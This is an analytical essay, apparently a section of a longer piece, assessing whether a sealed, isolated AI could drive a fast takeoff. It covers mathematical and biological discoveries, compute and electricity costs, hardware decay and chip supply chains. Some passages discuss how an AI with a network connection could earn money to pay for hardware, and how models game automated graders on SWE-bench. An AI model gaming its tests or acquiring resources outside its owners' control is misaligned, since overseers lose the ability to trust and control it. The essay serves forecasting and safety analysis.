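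Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a positive answer to the invariant subspace problem in 2013, then withdrew their paper within days because of a gap in the argument. The answer is no, because an internal Claude model found an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace on November 14, 2026. Anthropic published the five-page proof on December 2. The model built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, based on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and showed that assuming such a subspace exists leads to a contradiction. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the auditors rebuilt the formal version of the proof, and three separate proof-checking programs accepted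 it.

OpenAI's models answered an equally old question about how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the models first found a way to reach 9/4 and then proved that no method can beat it. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks. Repeated shrinking would take the network below that minimum, so the faster method can't exist.

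In both cases a computer could check the formal proof step by step, so an AI can find out whether it has succeeded without any information from outside the data centre, and a failed attempt uses only compute. But Claude wasn't completely cut off. Nine days before it found the proof, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result, published in October, on a related but easier problem. A sealed system would have had to come up with that construction, or another one, by itself.

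Thought can also go far in engineering once people know the relevant physics. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Suppose a rocket has to gain 8 kilometres per second. If its exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh about 7 times as much with fuel as without. If the exhaust is half as fast, the ratio is about 55, which is why Tsiolkovsky preferred liquid fuels to gunpowder. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose a successful example, and we don't know how many similar calculations came to nothing. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed only that a rocket could work, and other people spent the following decades building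 engines and finding out why they failed.

### Proteins and drugs

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. AI companies said disease was their next target. According to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be relics of the past in under a decade. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that progress on problems whose answers a computer can grade does not carry over to tasks that need real experiments.

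OpenAI published a good test case the same month. Its researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it to design small proteins that would stick to a marked spot on each. The model wrote code to generate the shapes. A specialised biology model then proposed the sequences of amino acids, their building blocks, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 bound, or 10.9%. The hits were uneven, with 18 for one target and only one for another.

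An 11% success rate is impressive, since a random chain of amino acids would almost never bind to a chosen spot. But these were the AI systems' best picks, and 287 of them showed no binding. Nobody knew which 35 would work until Onava ran the tests. The design work also depended on earlier experiments, because such models learn from structures and sequences that biologists spent decades measuring. Some scientists quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* suspect that language models partly reproduce this training data. OpenAI's evidence against simple memorisation is that for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

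Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has got much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to design the molecule and to identify the protein it blocks, which nobody had previously linked to this kind of scarring. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally comes before approval. Each patient takes it for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if things go well.

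### What a fixed physical step does to the schedule

Suppose a project takes ten years, five of them thinking and five of them physical work. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take five years, so infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (physical share + thinking share ÷ speed-up in thinking)

| Physical share of the original time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
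|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Even if recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting approval took no time, the rentosertib trial would still need a year of treatment. This stage would then be three to four times faster. Better thinking alone couldn't achieve all of that speedup, since patients still have to turn up at a clinic. AI helped much more before the trials, when Insilico needed a target and a molecule.

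The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the physical work stays the same. A better scientist might need less of it. Someone who needs five years of experiments with a poor theory might need one year with a good one.

### Doing fewer experiments, or doing them at once

Choosing better experiments saves money. If each protein design has an 11% chance of binding, you need to test about 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. If the AI doubled the success rate, about 12 would be enough. But a laboratory can test 26 designs in the same batch, so testing 12 may take just as long. Better choices save time when they remove a whole round of testing, for example because the first batch contains a design that would otherwise have appeared in the third.

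Running trials in parallel has a similar limit. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres. With twice as many centres, it might find its patients sooner, and with more patients it could detect a smaller effect. But treating patients for 12 weeks would not show what happens to their lungs after a year, however many were treated. Parallel work helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other's results, because an experiment that depends on another's result has to be run after it.

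An isolated AI could at least learn more from the experiments people have already done. The link between rentosertib's target and lung scarring is a good example, although tests in patients were needed to show that blocking the protein might help. There are cleaner examples in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Claude had combined results from several papers, one of them published in 2000, to prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where they would all lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was 41.6%. Alpöge's proof has since overtaken this result.

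A finished text sometimes contains results that its publisher hasn't noticed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers, including Ryan Williams of MIT, found a second major result in the matrix multiplication paper. It concerns circuits of simple logic gates that check whether all the items in a list are different. The model had proved that the number of gates must grow faster than the list, a kind of result experts had sought since the 1970s.

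These cases make it likely that many more discoveries can be made just by reading the scientific literature. Nobody knows how many, and some fields surely offer more than others. A mathematical paper includes everything needed to check its conclusions, while a biology paper reports only what the researchers chose to measure. If they didn't measure what an AI needs to know, combining their paper with a thousand others may suggest an answer but can't confirm it.

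### Simulation

An AI could also run experiments on a computer. This works well when people know the rules and the calculation is small enough, as with AlphaGo Zero. It also works for plenty of engineering. An engineer who slightly misjudges the load on a bridge gets only a slightly wrong estimate of how far it will bend.

Other systems, such as a pinball bouncing between round posts, magnify small errors. Suppose the ball travels about 10 centimetres between bounces, and its radius plus the radius of a post is 2 centimetres. If the ball hits a post slightly off the predicted point, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next post it is about ten times further off. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre therefore grows to a centimetre in four bounces, and by then we can't predict whether the ball will hit the next post. If we measured the starting position 10,000 times more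 accurately, to about the width of an atom, we could predict only four more bounces.

A superintelligence would have the same problem, because it would lack information about the ball. It could still calculate how often balls end up in each part of the table. It could even play well by watching the ball and hitting it back with the flippers, but that requires a camera and control of the machine. Small errors also grow in weather forecasts, so better forecasts depend on better observations as well as better models.

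In biology, missing knowledge may be a bigger difficulty than chaos. A simulated patient can react only in ways that the simulation's rules allow. If a drug affects a protein that nobody has linked to the disease, those rules will probably leave the effect out. The AI could look for treatments that work in several plausible models of the body, but somebody would have to treat a patient to find out whether the models share a mistake. In the protein experiment, a simulation good enough to separate the 35 binders from the other 287 would have made most of Onava's work unnecessary. OpenAI's specialised models were among the best tools available for this, but they couldn't separate the two groups.

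### Good at its own tests

An AI that can't experiment outside the data centre can still get better at whatever it can check inside. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" ability, which helps find better AI algorithms, from "broad" ability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research, so the software loop could speed up without broad ability improving any faster.

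In the earlier example, an exponent of 1.2 sent algorithmic efficiency to infinity in under five years. Suppose that, with the same exponent, a 1% gain in efficiency at first adds 1% to broad ability, but this response weakens by 0.3% for every further 1% of efficiency. In Cunningham's model, the growth of broad ability speeds up only if 1.2 − 0.3 is above 1. It is 0.9, so that growth slows even as efficiency goes to infinity. If the response kept weakening at that rate, even infinite efficiency would raise broad ability only about 28-fold.

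Nobody has measured this weakening. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the link between efficiency and capability has held steady so far, but they looked at capability in general rather than broad ability specifically. They also call their split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. Narrow progress could include much of mathematics and programming, and some of it could carry over to other work.

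*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the stronger claim that an isolated AI improving itself would come to excel at its own tests and little else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs a data centre contains only descriptions of the work. Programming is an exception because published code is the work itself. There is plenty of advice on running a company or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any record of each step and its result.

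Some evidence of the problem already exists in programming, where tests are unusually good. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI training against such a grader could raise its score for a long time without writing code that maintainers would accept.

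"Little else" is probably too strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that matched or beat specialised ones on most of its computer tests of protein design, though not at predicting a complete structure. UA.News also reports that Claude models outperformed specialised ones at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Proteins are, as Reed could answer, closer to code than to running a company, because they can be written as strings of letters and there are huge public databases to learn from. But that also means "its own tests" could cover a lot of science. Narrow abilities can also be dangerous. An AI could practise finding software flaws on copies of the programs without understanding the businesses that use them.

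### Can it make its own data?

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI can produce most of the training data it lacks. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought points to how little data people need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice. Davidson thinks AI researchers could find a learning method as efficient as ours, test it on many different digital tasks, and then need only a small amount of real data to confirm that it works elsewhere. He also expects companies to buy whatever data is missing. They already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

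Reed replies that efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which workers have but never write down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step aloud, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He expects delays like this to stretch a takeoff over several more years. Other data depends on choices people haven't made yet. An AI can invent a restaurant and a million customers, but their tastes will be its own guesses about what real customers like.

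Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies, and sees a shortage of experts even for digital tasks. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems to design exercises in resisting attack, and the number it can hire is limited. AI could take over some of this work as it improves. But Davidson's argument about money doesn't apply to an isolated AI, which can't hire experts or buy their recordings.

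Reed's argument about learning is harder to dismiss. An AI might leave the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn them very quickly. Reed doubts that it could develop such a learning method in isolation, because it would have no realistic variety of problems to test it on. That seems too pessimistic, because the AI could invent thousands of games with hidden rules and see which method worked them out fastest. Unlike with the imaginary customers, it would know the right answers. The winning method might not work on a factory floor, because the AI would have designed every game itself. Even if it did work, the AI would still have to practise. An AI that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would need a car and 20 hours on the road, though many copies could share those hours if they had enough cars.

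## What does it take to keep such a system running?

Every copy of an AI takes up chips for as long as it runs. Somebody has to buy those chips, power them, cool them and replace the ones that fail. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, so cost estimates are usually per gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a typical power station.

Most estimates in late 2026 put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, including chips, between $30 billion and $50 billion. The low figure is Bloomberg's, for a site near Abilene, Texas. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) attributes $17.1 billion of it to chips and servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the high figure in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. In June he had estimated $50 billion to $60 billion and predicted that the cost would soon reach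 $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026).

Huang sells the chips, so he isn't a neutral source, but other estimates are close to his October figure. The brokerage Bernstein expects a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to cost $47 billion, as 許 reports in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers. Bloomberg's figure is lower mainly because it includes much less for computing equipment, which Bernstein puts at $32 billion.

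### The hourly cost of a copy

Bernstein's breakdown gives enough detail to calculate the hourly cost of running one chip. A gigawatt supports 3,557 racks of 72 chips, or about 256,000 chips. Each rack costs $9.1 million with its memory and networking, and the buildings, substations and cooling equipment add $15 billion for the whole site. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs by counting 24% of the price each year for servers and 13% for buildings, which repays the money with interest over the life of each. Dividing the gigawatt by the number of chips gives 3.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling.

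| Item | Purchase cost per chip | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the rack | $126,400 | $3.46 |
| Buildings, substations and cooling equipment | $58,600 | $0.87 |
| Electricity, 3.9 kW at 8 cents per kWh | none | $0.31 |
| Total | $185,000 | $4.64 |

This leaves out staff, repairs and taxes, and depends heavily on how long the hardware stays in use. In Epoch AI's full model, a gigawatt of previous-generation servers costs $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

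Running an AI on rented chips costs more per hour than running it on chips its owner has bought. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives August market rates of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for the B200, an older and weaker chip than Vera Rubin, and close to $3 for the still older H100. The cloud company Nebius set its list price for the B300 at $9.50 an hour from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

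One chip can serve many copies, because the copies share most of the work. Kimi K2.6, the most capable openly available model in May 2026, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. The chips must read the parameters to produce each new token (a short piece of text, often a single word), but one reading can serve hundreds of copies. Each copy also has its own record of the text it is working on, which the chips must read separately. That record is about 280 megabytes for 8,500 tokens and grows with the text.

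Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with this model if every user got at least 35 tokens a second. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. Dividing the totals by the number of chips and by 35 tokens a second gives the number of copies per chip. The last two columns use the Vera Rubin costs and power from above.

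| Text each copy keeps in view | Copies per chip | Cost per copy per hour | Power per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 168 | 3 cents | 23 watts |
| 25,000 tokens | 50 | 9 cents | 77 watts |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.2 | $1.10 | 930 watts |

Vera Rubin chips should run more copies than the older chips, so these costs are probably too high for Kimi K2.6. The costs could be too low for the leading closed models, whose sizes are secret. At 35 tokens a second, each copy would produce text about four times as fast as a person thinks, since Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second.

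Customers pay a lot more than this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so an hour of output at 35 tokens a second would cost $5.04, before any charge for input. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that it paid $3.76 per benchmark task for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, against $3.14 for Fable 5, mostly because the newer model wrote about 1.7 times as much. Long office tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5. These prices are still low next to wages. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of a software engineer's debugging, worth $50 to $100, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, if the model could do it.

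### Electricity for one copy and for billions

A one-kilowatt load uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. The chip costs far more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*, Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge its largest customers $55,000 for each Rubin chip, not including the rest of the rack. Even at the full 3.9 kilowatts, electricity costs $2,700 a year, which works out to about 7% of the hourly cost in the first table. If the price of electricity tripled, an hour on the chip would cost only 13% more.

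Other calculations also show that electricity costs much less than hardware. Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and still estimates that electricity for one gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year, compared with $7.9 billion for hardware depreciation. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* treats the cost of electricity as negligible in both countries.

Electricity also limits how many copies can run at once. Besides the AI chips, a data centre must power the other processors in its servers, the network and the cooling, and some power is lost along the way. Epoch AI estimates that at peak a data centre draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips do, so a gigawatt runs about 410,000 one-kilowatt chips rather than a million. The same gigawatt runs 256,000 Vera Rubin chips, enough for about 1.1 million copies with 128,000 tokens of context each.

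At that rate, one copy for each of the world's eight billion people would take about 7,400 gigawatts, twice the world's average electricity supply. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Our World in Data puts their share of the world's electricity at 1.5%, which implies an average supply of about 3,700 gigawatts. If each copy had a context of only 8,000 tokens, they would together need about 190 gigawatts, or 5% of the supply.

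At Bernstein's price, 7,400 gigawatts of data centres would also cost about $350 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Even a 100-gigawatt computing cluster would cost $5 trillion at Huang's October price. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for expecting one by 2030 for $1 trillion. Making chips in larger numbers could lower their price, but each chip would still need its power.

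### How the brain compares

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. By coincidence, that is close to the 23 watts used by a copy of Kimi K2.6 with a short text in view, though Kimi K2.6 can't do everything a person can. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. A Vera Rubin chip can do about 3.5 × 10^16 low-precision calculations per second, or 35 times as many, so matching one brain's calculation rate takes about 110 watts.

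Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that chips running a model achieve between 5% and 30% of their top speed, which raises the power needed to match the brain's calculations to between 370 and 2,200 watts, or roughly 20 to 110 times what the brain uses. The comparison is shaky because nobody knows how much useful calculation the brain does. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could support in 2025. Dividing the chips' computing power by the brain's gave about 100,000, while comparing how much text models and people process gave seven million, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 300 million.

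Physics would allow much better machines than either brains or chips. Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit comes from a short formula:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If each calculation erases ten bits, as in the earlier estimate for a perfect chip, 10^15 calculations per second would need about 30 millionths of a watt. The brain uses nearly 700,000 times as much.

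### Would energy stop a fast takeoff?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who worked on the chip-rental company Vast.ai, thinks very little of that room for improvement is usable. Landauer's figure applies to an ideal erasure, which can be slow and may go wrong. A working computer has to erase bits quickly and reliably, and it also uses a lot of energy to send signals along wires. Cannell concludes that the brain is already close to the best a practical machine could do with the same power supply.

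Cannell uses this against a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code on ordinary hardware and quickly becomes vastly more intelligent. Such an AI would need a huge gain from software, from better chips made in today's factories, or from a completely new way of making things. Cannell expects brain-like ability to require brain-like amounts of computing, which rules out most of the software gain. If the brain is near the practical limit, better chips can't provide a gain of many orders of magnitude either.

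His argument about speed depends on memory. By his estimate, a graphics chip does about as many calculations per second as a brain, using 30 times the power, but it can store and move only a thousandth as much data. Holding one brain-sized network would therefore take around 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed. A million chips could run more copies, but they wouldn't make one mind think a thousand times faster. Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6 follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The parameters alone fill the memory of nearly three chips. Running hundreds more copies then takes few extra resources, but beyond a certain number the copies slow each other down.

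Cannell accepts that energy doesn't tightly constrain the first human-level AIs, but he thinks it does constrain superintelligence. In his view, a system that could clearly overpower humanity would need more computing power than all human brains combined, and the world doesn't generate enough electricity to run much more than that on graphics chips.

Oliver Habryka replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and accept the inefficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out that electricity was less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so chip designers could afford to waste it. Cannell estimated that running one human-level agent would cost $2,000 to $20,000 a year, and Kokotajlo thought $2,000 was nothing for such a machine. Another critic noted that SpaceX's employees burn about as many calories as the same number of schoolchildren,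 so energy use is a poor guide to what a group can achieve.

The figures for late 2026 support Kokotajlo on money. Electricity is still only about 7% of the cost, and the most expensive copy in the table above, at $1.10 an hour, would cost about $9,600 to run nonstop for a year. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Cannell also argued that a one-gigawatt data centre with a million chips was out of reach, because he thought it would cost over $100 billion and that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 suitable chips a year. Nvidia has since sold millions, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs about half what he expected. Money did make up for inefficiency, but it took an entire industry several years, so this is weak evidence that an AI could do the same in weeks.

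Cannell's argument about the number of copies is stronger. Running billions of copies with long contexts would take more electricity than the world produces, unless chips or software became much more efficient. But as several of his critics argued, an AI might become dangerous long before there were billions of copies.

The critics' answer also doesn't work for an isolated AI, because it depends on buying more hardware. With a fixed power supply, the AI can run more copies only by reducing the power each one uses. How much this limit matters depends on how much the AI needs to improve. A sealed gigawatt site could run between one million and 43 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, while Epoch AI counted only about 10,000 people working at the leading AI companies in 2025.

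### Who pays

An isolated AI earns nothing, so its owner has to cover all its costs. The owner has paid most of them by the time the data centre opens. Running a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips costs about $700 million a year in electricity, plus staff and repairs, which together are small compared with the $47 billion spent on building the data centre.

The larger cost is the income the owner gives up. Huang says a gigawatt can bring in about $40 billion a year. That is nearly $18 an hour for each Vera Rubin chip, almost twice Nebius's list price for a B300, so his figure looks optimistic. At Nebius's price, 256,000 chips would earn $21 billion a year if customers rented them all around the clock. By either estimate, a company that sealed off a gigawatt for one AI's private research would give up many times the electricity bill.

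A system that sells its work can use the revenue to buy compute and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with this revenue, acceleration sustains itself only if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.59, as in their calculation, the economic loops have to contribute more than 0.41. For an AI with no effect on the economy, they contribute nothing, so the strength of the software loop alone has to exceed 1.

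Nobody has measured the economic loops well enough to say whether they reach 0.41, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to be slower than the software loop. But the leading companies are clearly turning money into compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing more than tenfold a year, so sales have been covering a growing share of that spending.

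An AI with a network connection and no rich owner could also earn enough to pay for its hardware. If a B200 rents for $5.65 an hour, a copy with 128,000 tokens in context would need to earn about $1.35 an hour to cover its share of the rent. If it could sell its output at Fable 5.2's price, it would take in almost four times that. Finding customers would be much harder, since people can already buy from Anthropic.

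Most of the industry's growth depends on investors too, and by the autumn of 2026 some of them were worried. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter. By October, the yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, was close to 15%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes a two-week fall in AI shares as investors questioned whether such companies could earn enough to justify their debts.

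Interest affects the hourly cost of a chip more than electricity does. Repaying a rack over five years at 15% interest takes about 30% of its price each year instead of 24%. That would add about 84 cents to a Vera Rubin chip's hourly cost, nearly three times what its power costs.

Demand for the chips was still strong. According to the same report, rents had risen 120% since January for the B200 and 35% for the H100, though Silicon Data's figures, which run only to August, show a much smaller rise for the B200. An Epoch AI case study published in August found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute for leading AI companies. That was before the October sell-off, which could still make the weaker borrowers stop building. A shortage of financing would not switch off existing data centres. If an owner went bankrupt, the creditors would have good reason to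 keep the data centre running as long as it earned more than its power and upkeep cost.

### If nobody came to repair it

The three- and seven-year lives in the cost estimates are accountants' assumptions about when hardware loses its value, not measurements of how soon it breaks. Rental data gives a better idea of that. Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips cost more to hire in October 2026 than in January, so some chips clearly last six years. However, only the chips that survived are still on the market, and technicians have maintained them.

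Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips training its Llama 3 models in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The chips or their memory caused nearly 60% of them. Software handled almost all the restarts, and people had to do significant work on only three occasions. But restarting on a spare server works only while there are spares, and somebody has to keep repairing the broken servers.

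These figures give a rough idea of how fast an unattended cluster would shrink. If all of the roughly 250 chip faults had been permanent, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year, and half after seven years. Many of the faults were probably temporary, which would make the decline slower. But the chips came eight to a server, and if one dead chip disabled its whole server, half the cluster could be gone in ten months. The AI could slow the decline by learning to work around dead chips.

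In 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick tested a data centre with no technicians by lowering a sealed steel cylinder full of servers and dry nitrogen into the sea off Orkney, in Scotland. When it was raised two years later, six of its 855 servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft thought that the nitrogen and the absence of people knocking the equipment both helped. This is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for years without anybody touching them. It is weaker evidence about AI hardware, because the whole cylinder used about 240 kilowatts, hardly more than the 220 kilowatts of a single Vera Rubin rack. The cylinder also relied on a cable from the shore for its electricity.

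An AI could keep running after losing most of its chips. A gigawatt site that had lost 99% of them would still have over 2,500, enough to run about 10,000 copies of Kimi K2.6, each with a 128,000-token context, though far fewer copies would be left to do research.

A cooling failure acts much faster. In a modern AI data centre, pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and a separate stream of water carries the heat outdoors. A 220-kilowatt rack gives off enough heat to warm 100 litres of water by one degree every two seconds. If the flow stopped, the chips would have to slow down or switch themselves off within minutes. Operators install spare pumps, so one breakdown wouldn't stop the site, but leaks, blocked filters and worn bearings would gradually use up the spares. If the data centre's staff disappeared but the power company kept operating, cooling failures would probably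 stop large parts of the site before chip failures did. Nobody seems to have tested this by leaving a modern AI data centre unattended for a few years.

If people stopped working everywhere, electricity would probably fail first. Many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and operators have to keep supply and demand on the grid in balance. Uptime Institute surveys have regularly found that power problems are the most common cause of serious data centre outages even when people are at work. Backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two, and a gigawatt site would burn roughly six million litres of diesel a day. On-site gas turbines need a working pipeline. Batteries, as Ostrovsky notes, run down after a few hours, so a site with its own solar panels might have to shut down most of its chips every night. The site would last only as long as its panels, batteries and pumps,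 unless the AI had robots that could repair them.

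## How quickly could it get more chips and power?

An isolated AI can't order its own hardware, so its compute grows only if its owner buys more chips and finds electricity for them. The owner could start with chips that already exist. At the start of 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Some become available whenever a rental contract ends. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, whose company SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, describes AI companies outbidding other customers for them.

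A rich owner might multiply an AI's compute within weeks this way, but everyone else would have less. Increasing the world's total compute requires making new chips, which takes months even in a factory that is already running.

### From quartz to a finished chip

Quartz consists of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until it has fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers then melt the silicon, slowly pull out a single large crystal, slice it into discs 30 centimetres across and polish them. The whole process takes a month or two. Five companies make most of the world's wafers.

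The scarcest mineral in this chain is the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for molten silicon. Most of it comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production at both companies in September 2024, but they resumed within weeks, and chipmakers had stockpiles.

Chips take surprisingly little silicon. By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 231,000 wafers, 170,000 of them for memory. A blank wafer weighs about 128 grams, so together they contain about 30 tonnes of silicon, roughly one large lorry-load. The world is in no danger of running out of silicon, but losing Spruce Pine for a year could do real damage.

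The blank wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, which builds circuits on them in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it from a stencil called a mask, and add or remove material where the light fell. One of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers has around 70 layers. At the industry's usual pace of a day to a day and a half per layer, it spends 10 to 15 weeks in the fab. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

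Very few people touch the wafers. Vehicles on overhead rails carry them from machine to machine in sealed pods. Technicians repair and adjust the machines, and engineers work out why some chips fail.

About 20 of the 70 layers are so fine that they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. In each machine, a laser hits falling droplets of tin until they glow, and a series of nearly perfect mirrors directs the light onto the wafer. ASML tests the machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and puts it back together, which takes many months. ASML makes about 70 machines a year. Patel expects it to make only a little over 100 a year by 2030, because few specialists can make parts such as the mirrors and training more takes a long time.

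We can work out how many of these machines a gigawatt of chips needs. Counting the memory, Patel estimates about two million EUV exposures, where one exposure means one layer on one wafer. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

exposures per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

Two million divided by 590,000 is about 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5. So 3.5 machines, costing about $1.2 billion, can make a gigawatt of chips every year.

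TSMC makes the processor dies, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to them. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates that testing the processor wafers and cutting them up takes one to four weeks. Joining the dies and memory into one package, final assembly and more testing take about eight more weeks. TSMC does most of this packaging.

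### A building and a power supply

Assembly workers then fit the chips into racks and connect the cables and cooling hoses, which adds a month or two, including installation. Electricians and pipefitters can build the data centre in the meantime. Patel says construction takes less than a year, and that Amazon has done it in eight months.

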